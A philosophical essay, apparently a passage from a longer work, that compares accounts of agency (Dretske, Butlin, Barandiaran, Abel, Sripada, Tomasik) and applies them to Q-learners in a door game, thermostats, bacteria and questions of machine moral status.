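The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a requirement that rules out the thermostat. His argument starts from the premise that an action is behaviour governed by thought. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) explains the requirement with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Because the pellets taste good, the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. The state then serves as an indicator of pellets, which for Dretske makes it a simple belief. It causes the bird to peck because of what it indicates, so the peck is an action.

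Daniel Dennett objected that evolution or a designer could also set up this connection, so it isn't clear why learning has to. One answer is that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself, and it assumes its conclusion, that thermostats and plants aren't agents. He adds that an agent may need some independence from the information that went into its original design, but he accepts Dretske's learning requirement without fully defending it.

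Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures by comparing its answers with the correct ones. After training, certain patterns of activity in the network correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation they cause it to answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, even though it pursues no goal.

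In Butlin's view, AlexNet has no use for the effects of its outputs, since labelling one picture has no influence on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner can change its situation by acting, so it can learn to choose an action that is unrewarding now but leads to reward later.

For example, suppose a learner stands in a hall with two doors. The left door pays 0.2 and ends the game. The right door pays nothing but leads to a room with a box worth 1. A Q-learner corrects its value for the right door with this error:

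error = reward + 0.9 × (value of the best action in the next room) − Q

The factor 0.9 discounts later rewards. If the learning rate is 0.3, all values start at 0 and the learner explores the right door four times, opening the box each time, its values change as follows:

| Trip | Value of the right door | Value of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

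By the fourth trip, the right door is worth more to the learner than the 0.2 behind the left door, although opening it has never brought an immediate reward. The learner will now prefer the right door because it leads to the box. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and treats it as the mark of agency. An agent must respond selectively to its inputs as a result of learning, and that learning must be sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs and rewards.

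On this view, a program that plays the door game by picking doors and updating their values after each arrow is not an agent, even though it selects actions and learns from the results. Choosing repeatedly between two doors is a multi-armed bandit problem, and Butlin holds that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents. The situation is the same after every choice, so there are no later situations to steer towards. The program may not even meet Dretske's conditions, because the doors look the same on every trial and it has nothing to respond to selectively.

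The students in the 2019 experiment were agents because of everything else they had learned to do. But the part of the brain's learning that the game could reveal doesn't, on Butlin's view, require agency.

Butlin may draw this line in the wrong place. A player sometimes opens a door to learn how good it is and choose better later. This changes the player's knowledge but not the doors, and a learner that plans for the change treats its future knowledge much as the other learner treats the room with the box. Butlin's "not generally" allows for such a learner. A simple Q-learner that explores at random doesn't plan this way and would still fail.

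### Whether the past matters

According to Butlin, whether an output is an action depends on how the system came to produce it. On this view, a program that can no longer learn because engineers froze it after training is still an agent, since its earlier learning explains what it does. A program that learned to copy an agent's choices from a list of correct answers is not an agent, even if it behaves identically.

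The yoked copy falls between these cases. It learned from rewards, has the same values as the selecting copy, and will play just as well if the researcher disconnects the mechanism. However, none of its outputs affected its situation during training. Butlin argues that language models that have only learned to predict the next word are not agents, partly because their outputs had no effect on their later inputs in training. Applied strictly, this argument would also exclude the yoked copy, at least at first. That seems too strict, because the yoked copy learned where each action leads, which an imitator need not have done.

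(Many language models have had other training as well. Butlin mentions one that developers refined by reinforcement learning, and Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describes reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems. An argument about pure word prediction doesn't automatically apply to those models.)

Butlin cares about history because agents can succeed or fail. A glacier moves, but it isn't supposed to get anywhere. A heart is supposed to pump blood because natural selection preserved pumping, but it has a function rather than a goal. Butlin thinks goals arise when a whole system learns to produce outputs because they bring more reward over a series of interactions.

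If history is essential to agency, a perfect replica of a living person that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first. Butlin accepts this, but others will see it as a reason to reject the theory, since the replica would weigh the same considerations as the original and act the same way. The dispute is partly about what a theory of agency is for. History helps explain why a system has its goals, but it isn't needed to predict what the replica will do next.

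### Acting for reasons

A learner that opens the right door to reach the box may not have a reason for doing so, because its value for the door is a single number built up from earlier rewards. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that learners which use a model to search ahead can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons, and that other reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a more basic form of agency.

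The two kinds of learner behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose both have long experience of the hall and value the right door at 0.9, then see through a window that the box is now empty. A learner that searches ahead can work out that the right door leads to nothing and take the 0.2 behind the left door at once. The Q-learner cannot use what it saw, so it has to make nine fruitless trips before its value for the right door falls below 0.2.

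Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, also require more than goal-directed behaviour for agency. Their criteria include action grounded in beliefs and desires, and coherent action that follows from a model of the world. The model-free learner that Hassall and colleagues had in mind has no such model, while a person playing the door game has one but has little use for it in the game.

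Haggard's features of volition include responding to reasons and having no external trigger, and they are harder to apply to programs. A program that plans ahead responds to reasons in a limited sense, but it usually acts only when something prompts it. One that presses a key at random moments has no obvious external trigger, but it also has no reason to press the key. The case for volition is weak in both, and combining them wouldn't obviously strengthen it, because a program that carried out a good plan at a random moment would still have no reason for acting at that moment.

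### Staying in existence

A more demanding tradition bases its account of agency on living things. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, to be an active source of its interactions with them, and to regulate its activity by its own norms. They define agency as what an autonomous organisation does when it adapts its exchanges with its environment in a way that helps sustain it. A bacterium that swims towards food is an agent in this sense, because it builds its own membrane, drives its own movement, and depends for its survival on what it does.

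Being the source of an action doesn't have to mean supplying most of the energy or causing every stage. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who slips fall in much the same way, but only the diver acts. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the difference with three equations, given here in simplified notation:

dS/dt = F(S, E, c)

dE/dt = G(S, E, c)

Δc = H(S), at certain times

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and c is the conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike, since each changes the other. The third applies only when the system changes the conditions, as a diver does by leaving the ground, after which the diver's motion is mostly due to gravity.

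In the door game, selecting a door corresponds to the jump. Everything that follows can be the same for the selecting copy and the yoked copy, but only the selecting copy initiated it. The yoked copy resembles another of Barandiaran and colleagues' examples, a kitten warmed by its mother. The warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own standards, but the mother is the source of the interaction. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease fail to count as agency for the opposite reason, because they come from the person but serve no norm.

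Most reinforcement learners don't meet the definition's requirements for individuality and norms, because an observer decides which parts of a computer belong to the learner and a programmer decides what counts as a reward. The definition doesn't restrict agency to living organisms, but an artificial agent would have to depend on its own activity to keep going. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-sustaining chemical systems to human autonomy.

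One difficulty is that people often pursue goals that have nothing to do with survival, or that threaten it. A hunger striker, for example, acts as deliberately as anyone. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that belong to self-sustaining psychological or cultural forms of life as well as to the body. This accounts for the hunger striker, but it also weakens the case against machine agency, since a robot's network of learned habits might sustain itself in a similar way.

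The theories disagree about quite simple cases:

| System | Controls outcomes | Meets Dretske's conditions | Learns instrumentally | Sustains itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | no | no | no |
| Image classifier | yes, over whether its label is right | yes | no | no |
| Q-learner in a random door game | no | doubtful | no | no |
| Q-learner in the hall with the box | yes | yes | yes | no |
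| Bacterium swimming by an inborn mechanism | yes | no | no | yes |

The Q-learner in a random door game is the weakest candidate for agency, although it most closely matches the learner that Hassall and colleagues inferred from their recordings.

### Where to draw the boundary

Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference, by which they mean a set of prior decisions about how to describe the system. They take four properties of agency, based largely on those of Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that whether a system has each one depends on such a decision.

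The first of these is the boundary of the system. If a program uses a random number generator to pick between two equally valued doors, we can treat the generator as part of the learner or as part of its surroundings. The choice meets Haggard's condition of having no external trigger in the first case but not in the second.

Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables a causal model includes, and whether it has a goal depends on what we accept as one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as pursuing 20 degrees, and a rock as pursuing the bottom of a hill. Any behaviour is optimal for a reward function that gives zero for everything, because no alternative would earn more. The fourth property, adaptation, also depends on the description. A program with a fixed rule adapts in the sense that it does different things in different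 situations, but not in the sense of changing what it does in the same situation.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument, without a formal proof or an exact definition of a frame. The argument is strong against anyone who hopes to identify agency from a list of inputs and outputs alone, because the two copies in the opening example have the same list.

Even if agency depends on the frame, some frames may be better than others. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but there is a correct answer once we have chosen. Similarly, once we have drawn a boundary around each copy, an experiment will show that only one influences which door opens. To make the yoked copy the source of its actions, we would have to include the mechanism and the other copy inside its boundary. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame,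 and mention Dennett's suggestion of treating a system as an agent when doing so is useful.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that not every individual can need an observer to draw its boundary, because the observer would then need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it produces its own boundary. That is a good reason to think some boundaries are less arbitrary than others. But it doesn't settle every case, such as whether a blind person's cane is part of the person using it to find their way.

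### People as reinforcement learners

If people are reinforcement learners, the contrast between human agents and mere programs may be smaller than it seems. Sripada points to reinforcement learning models of economic choices, bodily movements, attention and deliberation, but calls it an open empirical question whether they describe us correctly. He argues that if they do, we are not truly responsible for our actions.

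Sripada's argument is based on the reward function, which specifies what the learner ultimately pursues. Suppose it gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The learner might take grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is, but it can't take them knowingly and competently when cheese is available. It also can't learn to value grapes more for their own sake, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. If we replace cheese and grapes with cruelty and kindness, we get a learner that can't knowingly and competently be kind. Sripada thinks that intuitively such a learner isn't morally responsible for its cruelty.

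Sripada argues that making the learner more complex doesn't help, and that adding randomness only makes it less predictable. A higher-level reward function could revise the lower one, but then the higher one would be fixed. He also rejects a comparison an optimist might draw between reward functions and the initial beliefs of a Bayesian learner, which matter less as evidence accumulates. In the door game, the starting value of 0.5 is like an initial belief, because experience corrects it. The decision to count a green arrow as 1 is like the standard of accuracy, and no number of arrows will change it.

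This argument is about responsibility, and a learner could be an agent without being responsible for anything, which is how most people think of animals. But the argument also applies to volition. If an action is volitional only when it originates within the agent, someone could object that a learner's actions originate in a reward function that evolution or a programmer supplied.

The argument may apply too widely. Any being that cares about something for its own sake has to start with some aims already in place, whether or not it learns by reinforcement, and Sripada himself traces the problem to the general structure of machine learning. We also don't usually think less of a kind person because they could never knowingly choose cruelty. If someone with fixed aims can deserve praise, we need a reason to think they can't deserve blame.

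### Feelings and moral status

Some writers draw conclusions about consciousness and ethics from learning itself. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argues that present-day artificial learners deserve a very small but nonzero amount of moral consideration. He reasons that sentience comes in degrees, that these programs share important operations with animal brains, and that the shared operations are relevant to welfare.

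The similarity Tomasik has in mind is largely between dopamine signals and prediction errors. Yet he also stresses that learning is different from liking. A trained animal's dopamine rises when a cue predicts food, while most of the pleasure comes from eating it. In the learning rule, pleasure would correspond to the reward r, not the prediction error. This leaves a gap in the argument, because he doesn't connect feeling good with computing prediction errors, the operation that programs most clearly share with brains. It also means that a larger reward positivity after a free choice, even if it is a prediction error, wouldn't show that the win felt better.

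We also can't tell from the numbers in a program whether it is having a good or a bad time. Suppose a learner plays 100 trials, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the programmer adds 2 to every reward, a win earns 3 and a loss earns 1. Every way of playing now earns 200 more, so the best way to play is the same, but the learner never receives a negative reward. Tomasik finds it absurd that this change could turn suffering into happiness. He considers several other ways to tell the two apart, such as whether the learner seeks a situation or tries to avoid it, but doesn't think any of them fully settles the matter.

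Tomasik also doesn't think learning is necessary for moral importance. If an illness stopped an elderly woman from updating the values she assigns to actions, she could still talk about her experiences, and he would care about her as much as before. A reinforcement learner could also learn to behave exactly like a thermostat, and he sees no clear reason to care about one and not at all about the other. He accepts that this extends a minuscule amount of concern to route planners and perhaps even to folding proteins. Many readers will take that as a sign that an earlier step in the argument is wrong.

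Steve Torrance, whom Tomasik quotes, objects to treating consciousness as a matter of the moral attitude we adopt. He argues that his own consciousness is a fact he knows about, whatever anyone else decides. Tomasik replies that even if consciousness is all or nothing, we should give these programs some probability of having it, and therefore some moral weight. But without an estimate of that probability, we can't know whether the weight is ever large enough to affect a decision.

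Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, treats consciousness and good or bad feeling as separate requirements for sentience, which he defines as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Sentience is arguably enough for a being to matter morally. His initial idea is that such experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. A learner that assigns a value of 0.9 to one door and 0.2 to another might represent the doors in a similar way, but that doesn't settle whether it is conscious.

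On views like these, the yoked copy would matter as much as the selecting copy because it receives the same rewards and holds the same values, even though it has less claim to be an agent. But for people, having no choice can itself be a loss.
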